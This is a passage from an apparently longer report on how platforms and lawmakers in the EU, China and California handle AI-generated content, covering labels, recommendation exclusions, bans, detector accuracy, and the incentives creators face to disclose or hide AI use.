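Most large platforms label AI-generated content and otherwise rank it like anything else. Snapchat and Deezer keep wholly AI-generated work out of their recommendations, and Spotify does so for artists whose public face is AI-generated. Meta limits the reach of realistic AI posts only when their makers fail to label them. Two music services, Bandcamp and Tidal, have adopted bans. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have focused on disclosure. Their main laws neither require platforms to rank AI-generated content lower nor forbid it.

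Press coverage often blurs these differences. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, August 2026) reported that almost every platform was looking at restrictions on AI-generated content. ("Slop" means low-quality AI output.) The article lists steps by eight platforms, but only Snapchat's removes a whole class of AI-generated content from recommendations. The others concern labels, payment, spam, user settings or reporting tools.

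### Labels

YouTube has labelled AI content since 2024, at first relying on creators to declare it. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that from May 2026 it would add the label itself if its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared. The label appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. For animated or otherwise unrealistic videos, the notice appears only in the expanded description.

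YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare AI use if AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, generates a realistic scene that never happened, or creates music that is the main focus of the video. It exempts beauty filters, captions, AI help with a script or thumbnail, and a clone of the creator's own voice. The historian in the earlier example, who has a synthetic voice read a script, would therefore be exempt if the voice were a clone of the historian's own.

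YouTube says that an AI label alone does not change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. Creators who consistently fail to disclose AI-generated content face penalties, including removal of their videos and suspension from the programme that pays them.

TikTok also requires creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and has told them that the label does not affect distribution. In May 2024 it began automatically labeling files that carry C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made, in a format shared across the industry. Creators such as the historian, whose work falls under TikTok's broad definition of AI-generated content, therefore have their work labeled but do not directly lose reach.

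Music services rely more on what suppliers tell them. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, reports that Apple Music introduced tags for AI-generated music, lyrics and artwork in 2026. According to Giella, the tags depend on disclosure rather than detection.

### Exclusion from recommendations

Since 2025, Deezer has excluded AI music from its recommendations, but only tracks that its detector finds to be fully AI-generated. Listeners can still find these tracks by searching, and their makers can still earn royalties on genuine plays. Wendel describes removing the tracks or ending their royalties only as possible future steps that need careful consideration.

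In July 2026, Snapchat applied a similar rule to Spotlight, its public feed of short videos. According to Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, wholly AI-generated videos are no longer eligible for recommendation. The maker's followers can still see them, The Next Web reports in *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight* quotes guidelines under which the ranking favours human-made work "even when AI-generated content has transparency disclosures".

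Snap exempts videos that users have enhanced or edited with Snapchat's own AI tools, and marks them as such. Its announcement does not define "wholly", so it is unclear how much a person must edit a generated video before it qualifies for recommendation.

Spotify's August 2026 rule is based on the artist's identity, not the music. Spotify defines an AI Persona as an artist whose public identity represents a photorealistic human generated by AI. From mid-September, these artists carry a badge, and Spotify excludes their music from editorial and algorithmic recommendations unless a listener shows deliberate interest, for example by following them. Artists can declare themselves AI Personas, and Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those above a certain audience size. Artists can appeal if they think the badge is a mistake.

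This rule can affect human musicians and miss AI music. A singer who writes and records her own songs but uses an invented photorealistic face could lose recommendations. A wholly AI-generated album by a "band" with a cartoon for its picture would not trigger the rule. The headline of TechCentral.ie's *Spotify to label 'AI personas,' exclude AI music from recommendations* (2026) therefore overstates the change. Under a separate quality rule, Spotify says it tries to keep spam, slop and low-effort content out of recommendations, and Giella reports that by October it had removed more than 50 million such tracks from recommendations.

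### Reach that depends on disclosure

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, bases its limits on recommendations on whether accounts are honest about AI, not on whether they use it. Its first rule of this kind, announced on August 31, 2026, covers Instagram profiles that feature an AI-generated person. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that Instagram limits recommendations for these profiles if they don't carry the label "AI-generated profile". Distribution doesn't change for profiles whose owners add the label themselves, according to Net Influencer. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need the label, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

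The second rule took effect on December 2, 2026 and covers individual posts on both platforms. A post needs a label if viewers could reasonably mistake its AI-generated image, video or sound for a real one. If Meta detects such a post without a label, it can exclude it from Instagram's Explore page, Reels suggestions and recommendations in the main feed, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The post may then reach only the account's existing followers. Accounts with several infractions can lose recommendations altogether.

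Clearly stylised work and minimal AI edits are exempt. Creators who lose reach can get it back by adding the label or asking for a review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). In a statement quoted in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026), Instagram concedes that its systems will sometimes be wrong.

Before December, Meta required labels on realistic video and audio, including reels with a realistic AI voiceover. The December rule extended this requirement to still images. The historian would therefore have to label the video on Instagram, but the labelled video would keep its full reach.

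Meta's and Snapchat's rules create opposite incentives for people who post AI-generated content. Suppose a realistic AI video would get 1,000 views from followers and 9,000 from recommendations, and the platform detects half of undeclared AI videos. The table gives the expected views, assuming that labels don't change how viewers respond.

| | Maker declares AI | Maker hides AI |
|---|---|---|
| Platform excludes only undeclared AI content | 10,000 | 5,500 |
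| Platform excludes all AI content | 1,000 | 5,500 |

Under the first rule, creators are better off disclosing their use of AI whatever the detection rate, while under the second they are better off hiding it unless the platform detects every case or adds a further penalty for concealment. Spotify's persona rule has the same weakness as the second, because artists lose their recommendations whether they declare themselves or Spotify identifies them.

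However, Meta's approach does not address the displacement of human creators, because a labelled AI influencer still competes with them for the same places in recommendations on the same terms. Bell (2026) notes in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that Instagram was not acting against other kinds of AI slop.

### Generic and mass-produced posts

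The Next Web reports that LinkedIn now keeps generic AI-generated posts out of recommendations and lets users report a post because it "seems like AI slop". Researchers had estimated that 41% of long posts on LinkedIn were probably AI-generated, so a rule against all of them would have affected a large part of the feed. The narrower rule should spare someone who uses AI to write up an original idea, but LinkedIn must judge whether a post is generic as well as whether it is AI-generated.

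YouTube bars mass-produced or repetitive videos from earning money through its partner programme, whether or not they are made with AI. A typical case is a channel that reuses one template with little variation. In July 2025 the company renamed this rule from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content". The policy does not itself lower a video's rank. Some press summaries describe it as a cut in payments for AI videos, but it also covers videos made without AI.

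A payment rule like this may affect mass producers more than a small ranking penalty would, because they earn a little from each of many videos. It would probably not affect the science-video business that Zou and Xu describe if each of its animations explains a different subject and a person checks it.

Rules on payment and ranking can also move in opposite directions. In April 2026, Snapchat deleted "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content" from its list of material that cannot earn money. Three months later, it stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos. Duong (2026) notes in *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* that the deletion means AI-generated videos could now earn money. Their makers may therefore be able to earn money from followers even though Spotlight no longer recommends the videos to anyone else.

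### Bans

In January 2026, the online music shop Bandcamp banned audio that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", according to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026). It also forbids using AI tools to imitate other artists or their styles.

Tidal, a streaming service, announced a narrower ban on November 24, 2026. From December 9 it will reject new tracks that are entirely AI-generated and start deleting old ones, and it expects to finish the deletions by the start of 2027. Boles (2026) reports in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that the ban applies when Tidal's own detection identifies a track as fully AI-generated or a distributor states that it was made solely with generative AI. Tidal expects to remove about 29 million songs and to turn away at least 80,000 a day.

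Tidal still allows AI-assisted tracks. The songwriter in the earlier example, who sings her own words and melody over a generated backing track, would be allowed to stay on Tidal but might be removed from Bandcamp. Tidal draws the line very close to full automation. In its *AI Policy*, the help page on its rules before the ban, Tidal accepted that a track that was 99% AI-generated might go unlabelled. It also took no action against AI-written compositions, so a person could record a song that a model wrote.

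Tidal had tried milder measures first. In June 2026 it began labelling wholly AI-generated recordings and stopped paying royalties on them, but they still made up 43% of deliveries in the 90 days before the ban. Tidal loses little by removing them, because 96% of the tracks with an AI label had no plays in the previous three months.

Under the June rules, artists could appeal against a wrong label. Boles found no report of an appeals process for deletions.

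### Filters that users control

A filter lets each user decide whether to see AI-generated content. Deezer has promised to add, before the end of 2026, a switch that removes fully AI-generated tracks, albums and the related artists from search results. Deezer already keeps these tracks out of everyone's recommendations, so the switch will mainly affect search. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, though fewer may turn on the setting.

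Tidal's filter goes further, though the coming ban will leave little for it to filter. Once a listener turns off AI-labelled recordings, Tidal won't play them at all, and it drops them from the listener's recommendations as those refresh. Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing pictures, lets users limit AI-generated content in their feeds. TikTok announced a similar control in November 2025, a slider that reduces AI-generated videos but does not remove them.

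All of these settings rely on the platform's labels, so they miss any AI-generated track or picture that the platform has not identified. A filter also changes the exposure of human work less than an exclusion does, because users who never open the settings see the same feed as before.

### Image and craft marketplaces

Most of the main image sites set their rules on AI within months of the release of the first popular image generators in 2022, well before the video and music platforms did. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, followed in 2024.

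| | Rule for AI-generated uploads | Effect on search and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | Accepts them if sellers label them (2022) | Buyers can filter them out |
| Shutterstock | Refuses them from contributors (2022) | None, since contributors cannot upload them |
| Getty Images | Refuses them (2022) | None, since contributors cannot upload them |
| Etsy | Accepts items made from a seller's own prompts if the listing discloses AI (2024) | The rules concern disclosure, not search position |
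| Pixiv | Requires a label (2022) and restricts bulk uploads (2023) | Separate rankings, and users can hide them |
| DeviantArt | Requires a label (2023) | Members can choose to see less of them |

Unlike the video platforms, Pixiv ranks AI-generated and human work separately. Separate charts keep AI-generated pictures from taking places on the charts for human work, and give AI artists a chart of their own. Ordinary tag searches, where many viewers find new art, still mix the two, so viewers who want only human work there have to use the filter.

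Upload limits directly restrict how much each account can post. On Pixiv, newcomers who used AI posted far more than established illustrators, so a limit set well above the human rate would affect few people who draw by hand. Platforms can enforce such a limit without an AI detector if it applies to every account.

Etsy also bans the sale of bundles of prompts, the written instructions that people give to AI generators, though it allows the sale of AI-generated pictures.

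### Exemptions for a platform's own AI tools

Many platforms that restrict AI-generated content also offer AI tools and treat the output of those tools differently. Snapchat's exemption for edits made with its own tools is the clearest example in a feed. The guidelines that Engadget quotes may allow more than the announcement does, because they favour human-made work over AI-generated content "created outside of Snapchat". Read literally, the guidelines would not lower the rank of a wholly AI-generated video made inside the app.

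Shutterstock and Getty Images sell pictures from their own generators but refuse AI-generated pictures from contributors. They do this because each company knows which pictures trained its own generator and can offer buyers some protection against copyright claims, which it cannot do for a picture that a contributor made with an unknown model. The effect on human photographers is less clear, because buyers may choose generated pictures instead of licensing theirs, whichever company runs the generator.

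YouTube creators can usually correct a wrong AI label, but not on videos made with its own generators, Veo and Dream Screen. According to PPC Land, labels are also permanent on files with verified C2PA metadata and on videos that YouTube's staff have reviewed. TikTok also automatically labels the output of its own AI effects.

A platform has good reason to label its own tools' output automatically, because it knows for certain where the file came from, but that doesn't justify giving the output more exposure. With such a boost, two identical clips would get different reach depending on which company's software made them, and the platform would gain users for its software. A rule meant to protect human creators should depend on how much of the work AI did, regardless of the tool.

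### The law in outline

Four sets of rules matter most for platforms. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act are European Union laws.

| | Whom it binds | Applies from | What a platform must do about other people's AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional users of AI systems | August 2, 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Digital Services Act | Hosting services and platforms | February 17, 2024 | Explain restrictions and disclose main ranking criteria |
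| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | September 1, 2025 | Check for marks and add visible notices |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers, then large platforms | August 2, 2026 for providers, January 1, 2027 for platforms | Show users provenance data and not strip it out |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output, including text, in a machine-readable way. People and companies that use AI professionally must tell the public when they publish a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and could pass as authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

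PPC Land (2026) reports that both duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but kept this date. It gave providers whose generators were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output.

The Next Web writes that the labelling duty covers anyone who publishes such material, but the exemptions are wide. A private person posting for fun has no duty under Article 50. A publisher doesn't have to label AI text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. The marking duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing. A wholly generated pop song by an invented singer is probably not a deepfake, because it doesn't resemble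 any existing person or event. Most of the tracks Deezer excludes may therefore need a machine-readable mark from the generator but no visible label from the uploader.

The Act applies to a platform company if it also provides a generator, as Google does with Veo, or publishes deepfakes itself. It does not require platforms to look for AI-generated uploads or rank them differently. The machine-readable marks it requires make it easier for platforms to label or exclude AI-generated content if they choose to.

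### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a service to give the uploader a statement of reasons when it limits an item's visibility, including by demotion, because the item is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must set out the facts, the rule, any use of automated detection and the ways to contest the decision. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied these duties to X, ruling that the company had limited the reach of a user's account without properly explaining why.

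If Snapchat excludes a European creator's video as wholly AI-generated, it should therefore tell the creator. Online platforms above a certain size must also handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. How the rules apply to music services is less clear, because most of their catalogue comes from distributors under contract rather than directly from users.

Article 17 does not cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform can remove a spam farm's output without explaining each removal. Nor does it require a platform to explain why an item scored low in ordinary ranking. It is less clear whether a platform must explain a penalty such as the factor m(i). If the platform's terms state that AI-generated content gets less exposure, applying the factor looks like a demotion that the platform must explain to each uploader. If the platform presents AI origin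 as one ranking signal among many, it could argue that it only needs to describe the signal in general terms.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that strongly penalized AI-generated content would have to disclose this. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. That version could still include or exclude AI-generated content.

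The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Suitable measures listed in the Act include adapting recommenders and prominently marking realistic fakes. The European Commission could, for example, use these provisions to press a platform to limit the reach of political deepfakes. The provisions offer no obvious basis for protecting illustrators' incomes, because the Act does not list creators' loss of income as a systemic risk.

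### China

China's labelling measures give platforms the most detailed duties. AI services must add a visible label to synthetic text, images, audio and video where it could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users who upload AI-generated content must declare it. The platform then checks the metadata and labels the content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, or as suspected to be AI-generated if there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI.

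The three notices let a platform act on weak evidence without presenting it as certain. Under an exemption in the measures, a user who accepts responsibility for labelling a file can ask an AI service to provide it without a visible label. The service must keep a record for at least six months.

None of this sets a rank for AI-generated content. China's older rules on recommenders, in force since March 2022, come closer by requiring a platform that finds unlabelled synthetic content to label it before distributing it further. Distribution depends on disclosure, as under Meta's rule, but here the requirement is law and the platform must add the label. Shi and colleagues' study of a Chinese video app does not show how videos fare under the detailed labelling measures, because its year of data ended in May 2025, before those measures applied.

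### California

Since August 2, 2026, California has required providers of AI generators with more than one million monthly users to put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio that their systems produce. This data records where a file came from, and providers must also offer a free tool for detecting it. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January 2026.

The same amendment covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From January 1, 2027, they must check whether a file carries provenance data in a widely used standard format, tell users if the data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly remove it. Each violation can bring a $5,000 penalty.

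The California law does not cover text, so it does not apply to AI-written books or freelancers' proposals. It also does not require platforms to detect AI-generated content that carries no provenance data, which could include files whose uploaders removed it. A platform that complies will have reliable information about some AI-generated files, and the law lets it use that information in ranking or ignore it.

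## Can platforms tell AI-generated content from human work?

Platforms can recognise most unedited output from well-known AI generators. They do much worse when somebody has edited the output, when it comes from an unfamiliar generator, or when a person and a model made the work together. A platform has three sources of information about an upload's origin: the creator's declaration, data the AI tool attached to the file, and a classifier, which is a program that estimates from the content whether a model made it.

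### What creators declare

Only the creator knows how much of a work AI did, so a creator's declaration can be more precise than any detector. Declarations fail when creators don't make them or misread the rules. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags from TikTok and YouTube Shorts and checked some of them by hand. Creators had added most of TikTok's labels, and many videos that needed a label under TikTok's guidelines had none. On YouTube Shorts, labels often appeared on videos that did not meet the platform's criteria. YouTube doesn't show who added a label, but cautious creators may have added some of these.

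AI Forensics, a group that investigates platforms' algorithms, found that only about half of the posts with AI-generated images in TikTok's search results were labeled. On Instagram, 23% were labeled, but the sample was just 13 posts.

### Marks left by the AI tool

An AI tool can mark its output by writing metadata into the file, for example in the C2PA format, or by adding a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can read. Metadata is easy to lose, because a screenshot of a picture doesn't include it. A watermark can survive copying, but usually only the company that made it can read it.

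Platforms also miss metadata that is present in a file. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. IPTC, the news-industry body behind one of the metadata formats, explained many of the gaps in labeling.

| | Share labelled | Known gaps |
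|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Missed Meta's files because it reads C2PA but not IPTC's format |
| Pinterest | 67% | Missed Google's files because it can't read Google's version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About 50% | Caught all of OpenAI's files but missed Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's files, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Seems to read IPTC's format but not C2PA |

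LinkedIn and Pinterest had identical scores because each missed the output of one toolmaker out of three. The results were better than in Indicator's first audit in October 2025, when the five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts (33%). Every platform except Instagram improved.

A platform may know a file's origin even if it doesn't label the file. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A recommender could therefore act on information that users never see.

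Both audits used output from large companies' tools, and nobody was trying to hide that it was AI-generated. A creator who wants to hide AI use can strip the metadata or choose a generator that adds no marks. New laws should reduce the number of unmarked files, but compliance has been slow. The European Broadcasting Union (2026) reports that several large technology companies released detectors for AI content in the summer of 2026. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS then examined 13 companies that offer AI generators. Seven seemed to have no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

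### Detecting AI music

Classifiers don't depend on creators being honest or toolmakers cooperating. Developers train them on examples of human and AI work, and they can be nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 music detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks, including songs from the commercial generators Suno and Udio. They trained nine of the detectors on part of the collection and bought access to the other two, which are commercial. They also ran the nine on 8,672 human recordings from a separate archive, all uploaded before 2010. The table shows results for five of the detectors.

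| | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Pre-2010 human tracks wrongly flagged | AI tracks missed | AI tracks missed after a change of pitch or tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 0% | 20% | 0% | 4% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0% | 72% | 0% | 11% |
| Deezer's published method | 2% | 6% | 3% | 94% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 9% | Not tested | 29% | 42% |
| Resemble AI (commercial) | 71% | Not tested | 35% | 30% |

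ResNet18+Spec made almost no mistakes on data like its training data, but it labeled nearly three-quarters of the old recordings as AI-generated, though all of them were too old to be. It had probably learned features of its training collection, such as how the files were encoded, as well as signs of AI. Resemble AI did worse than chance, but its makers designed it mainly to detect fake speech.

Deezer's published method detects regular peaks that a generator leaves in a recording's frequencies. Changing the recording's pitch or speed moves the peaks, so the method misses almost all AI-generated tracks altered this way. It can also fail on generators it wasn't trained on. When Liu and colleagues left one generator at a time out of the training data, the method caught 98% of Suno's tracks but only 3% of those from Google's Lyria. Wendel says that Deezer can add practically any similar generator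 to its detector if it has examples, and that the company has made progress on detecting unfamiliar ones.

Deezer's commercial detector is probably much better than the version in the benchmark. Deezer (2026) says that it misses 0.2% of AI tracks, and Deezer's *Detect AI music* puts its rate of wrong flags below 0.01%. The company can use more data than the benchmark's ten-second clips, and it can demand stronger evidence before it flags a track. Deezer was receiving about 95,000 non-AI tracks a day in spring 2026, so a rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag fewer than ten a day, while the benchmark's 2% would wrongly flag about 1,900.

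Since January 2026, Deezer has licensed its AI-music detector to other companies, including streaming services. If several services adopt it, a musician whose style triggers false positives could lose recommendations on all of them.

### Edited and mixed music

Remixes and sped-up versions of human songs are harder to classify than clean recordings. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate AI versions of songs on YouTube from versions that people had edited by ordinary means. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds, was 81%. On ten-second clips, it mistook 28% of the edited ones for AI. The test covered only 97 uploads based on 15 songs.

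Whether a detector should flag work made partly with AI depends on the platform's rule. Liu and colleagues had an AI model remix human compositions, following suggestions from professional musicians. They counted a detector as wrong if it called a remix human, so ResNet18+Spec, which flagged every remix, got a perfect score. A platform that excludes only fully AI-generated tracks should want a detector that flags none of these remixes. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) warns that a yes-or-no verdict can unfairly penalise hybrid works, and asks developers to say which kinds of AI involvement their detectors flag.

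### Images, video and text

Image detectors vary widely in accuracy. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the war in Iran. ScamAI labeled six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine classified all 15 correctly. Fifteen photographs are too few to estimate error rates precisely, but the results show that some of these products would be dangerous as the sole basis for a penalty.

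The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones, and did well on real videos. Most detectors missed AI alterations to real photographs. The detector that Shi and colleagues tried missed almost a third of the labelled AI videos.

The New York Times also had a reporter read an AI-generated text aloud, and every detector correctly classified the recording as real. Audio detectors analyze only the voice, so they can't determine who wrote the words. They would presumably flag the historian's video because its voice is synthetic.

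Text detectors have become good at recognising ordinary AI writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 500-word passages. The human passages came from 99 well-known writers and predated ChatGPT. For the AI passages, Epoch AI gave three leading models either a simple prompt or five passages by a real author to imitate.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
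|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt (of 297) | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author (of 297) | 10% | 11% | 18% |

A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because each writer supplied five passages. Originality.ai's errors were concentrated in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages, so a short-story platform using it would wrongly flag human work more often than the overall rate of 4%. Imitation evaded detection best in scientific writing, where each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the AI passages.

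These results may not last. According to the Reuters Institute, Pangram can fail on AI text that someone has edited to sound human, on text from new models, and on text from base models, which have not had the later training that may give AI prose its typical style. Natural changes in how people write can also cause errors.

### How many flagged items are human?

The share of flagged items that are human work depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of uploads that are AI-generated. Suppose a platform gets 100,000 uploads, and its detector catches 95% of AI items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

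| | 44% of uploads are AI | 2% of uploads are AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI items | 44,000 | 2,000 |
| Human items | 56,000 | 98,000 |
| AI items flagged | 41,800 | 1,900 |
| Human items flagged | 560 | 980 |
| Human share of flagged items | 1.3% | 34% |

The first column uses AI's share of Deezer's daily uploads in spring 2026. The second might describe a site where AI is still rare. A flag from the same detector is nearly conclusive in the first case and quite weak evidence in the second. On a collection of recordings from before generative AI existed, every flag would be wrong.

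An individual human creator faces the same risk in both columns, a 1% chance of a wrong flag per upload. Someone who posts 100 items would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one of a musician's songs is likely to flag similar ones. A few people may therefore receive most of the wrong flags.

A platform can demand stronger evidence before it flags an item. If that cut the share of human items wrongly flagged to 0.1% and the share of AI items caught to 80%, only 6% of flagged items in the second column would be human. In the first column, however, the platform would miss 8,800 AI items instead of 2,200.

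Human review is the other safeguard. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* recommends it because a wrong flag can irreparably damage a musician's income and reputation. If each review took five minutes, 30 people could check the 2,880 flags in the second column in a working day, but the 42,360 in the first would require about 440 people. A platform flooded with AI-generated content could realistically review only the cases in which a creator objects.

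### Creators caught by mistake and by design

The loudest complaints from human creators concern faceless YouTube channels, whose makers never appear on screen. Many were making narrated explainers or ambient videos long before AI video tools existed. The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* reports that YouTube closed 16 channels in January 2026 for mass-producing low-effort videos, and that its algorithm then began to favour videos with a human face. Doctor NOS, a creator with 1.7 million subscribers, said most people who make similar faceless videos were losing their YouTube income. Some faceless creators have reportedly hired cheap on-camera hosts through Fiverr and Upwork.

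These complaints don't show that YouTube uses a missing face as a sign of AI. Doctor NOS was talking about payment, which YouTube decides separately from ranking. Faceless channels also compete most directly with AI videos, and if viewers have tired of the format, the recommender would show it less even without a rule about faces. If YouTube does use a missing face as a sign of AI, the sign is unreliable, because AI can generate a presenter and people can make original videos without showing their faces.

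Creators can lose reach or income under an AI policy in two ways. A detector may wrongly classify their work as AI-generated. They can contest this with evidence such as drafts, raw footage or the separate tracks of a recording, and a better detector would prevent the error. The platform may also apply a rule about behaviour as intended, such as YouTube's rule against mass-produced videos. In that case, proving that no AI was involved would not help the creator, and only a change in the rule would.

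YouTube enforces its behaviour rule on whole channels, so mistakes can be expensive for creators. The Next Web reports that a pattern across a channel's last 30 uploads can end payment for all its videos.

YouTube has also begun asking some viewers to rate how much a video feels like AI slop, on a five-point scale. These ratings may reflect how annoying viewers find a video more than whether AI made it. In a Deezer survey, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a real one. Random guessing on each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so either the AI songs sounded more human than the real one or the survey used an unusual scoring method. In either case, listeners' impressions are a poor test of who made a song.

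Spotify, YouTube and Meta all have ways to contest a wrong label, and Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that Spotify notifies the artists it believes to be AI Personas. These processes don't help musicians accused by outsiders, such as the websites 404 Media describes that track suspected AI music on Spotify. Fulton, who checks submissions by hand for one of these sites, admits that false positives are "going to happen".

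### Why hiding AI use can pay

Rules like Snapchat's, which exclude AI-generated content whether or not its maker declares it, reward hiding AI use. How heavily a platform must punish concealment to remove that reward depends on its detection rate and on what a declaration costs. Let L be the share of its reach that a declared AI item loses, d the chance that the platform catches an undeclared one, and P the share of reach that a caught item loses. A creator who declares AI keeps 1 − L of the reach. One who hides it keeps 1 − d × P on average. Hiding therefore pays whenever

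L > d × P

Suppose the platform catches half of undeclared AI-generated items. If declared items lose 30% of their reach, undeclared items that are caught must lose at least 60%, or creators would gain reach on average by not declaring. If declared items lose 60%, caught items would have to lose 120%. A single item can't lose more than all its reach, so the platform would also need to penalise the account's other posts.

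Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images in Indicator's audit. At that rate, a creator gets more reach on average by hiding AI use than by disclosing it if a label reduces reach by more than 14%, even if every caught post loses all its reach. The audit predates Meta's December 2026 rule, so detection may have improved since.

Evasion also makes flags less reliable. If creators of AI music learned to change the pitch of their tracks and detection fell from 95% to 50%, the flagged items in the second column of the base-rate table would be 1,000 AI and 980 human. About half of the penalties would fall on human creators, although the detector would flag their work no more often than before.

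### When should a platform require disclosure?

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform's choice between two policies. Under detection alone, the platform labels content its detector flags as AI-generated and imposes no penalty. Under mandatory disclosure, creators must declare AI use, and the platform penalises those it catches failing to do so.

Each creator makes one item. Human work has quality 1 and costs c to make, while AI work has quality v and costs a fraction δ of c. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. Its detector classifies an item correctly with probability β, whether AI or a person made it. Viewers value AI work with a label at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction differs between creators and is spread evenly from 0 to 1, because AI bothers the audience for some subjects more than for others. If the platform catches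 a creator hiding AI use, viewers apply a further discount k and the platform deducts a penalty p. The creator's profit from each option under mandatory disclosure is then

- human work: (1 − r) − c
- declared AI work: (1 − r) × f × v − δc
- hidden AI work: (1 − r) × [(1 − β) × v + β × (f × k × v − p)] − δc

Under detection alone, the profit from AI work is the last expression with k and p removed. The next table gives the results for the values in the paper's illustrations (β = 0.6, k = 0.8, r = 0.3, c = 0.5), assuming that AI work costs 60% as much as human work. The platform sets the penalty that earns it the most.

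| | AI as good as human work (v = 1) | AI better (v = 1.5) | AI much better (v = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators making human work, detection alone | 52% | 13% | 0% |
| Creators making human work, mandatory disclosure | 71% | 37% | 0% |
| Creators declaring AI, mandatory disclosure | 29% | 42% | 23% |
| Creators hiding AI, mandatory disclosure | 0% | 21% | 77% |
| Effect of mandatory disclosure on platform revenue | +3% | −3% | −7% |
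| Effect of mandatory disclosure on creators' total profit | −8% | −20% | −9% |

Requiring creators to disclose AI use earns the platform more only when both the quality of AI work and its cost savings are moderate. When AI is poor, nobody uses it, so the rule changes nothing. When its quality is moderate, the rule stops creators from using AI where their audience would dislike it. When AI is very good, the label mostly puts viewers off work they would have enjoyed. The platform then does best with no penalty for hiding AI use, so most creators hide it.

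In the model, mandatory disclosure always makes AI use more visible and lowers creators' total profit. It raises the total quality of the platform's content only if AI work is worse than human work. Once AI work is good enough, better detection also lowers the platform's revenue, because it labels more work that viewers would otherwise value. The platform would then have a financial reason to keep its detector weak.

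Wu and colleagues assume that human creators can correct a wrong flag through a free and always accurate appeal, so their model leaves out the harm that wrong flags do to people like the faceless YouTubers. The model's detector is equally accurate on AI and human work, while real detectors are often much more accurate on one than the other. Each creator in the model also makes only one item, so nobody can offset a penalty by posting hundreds.

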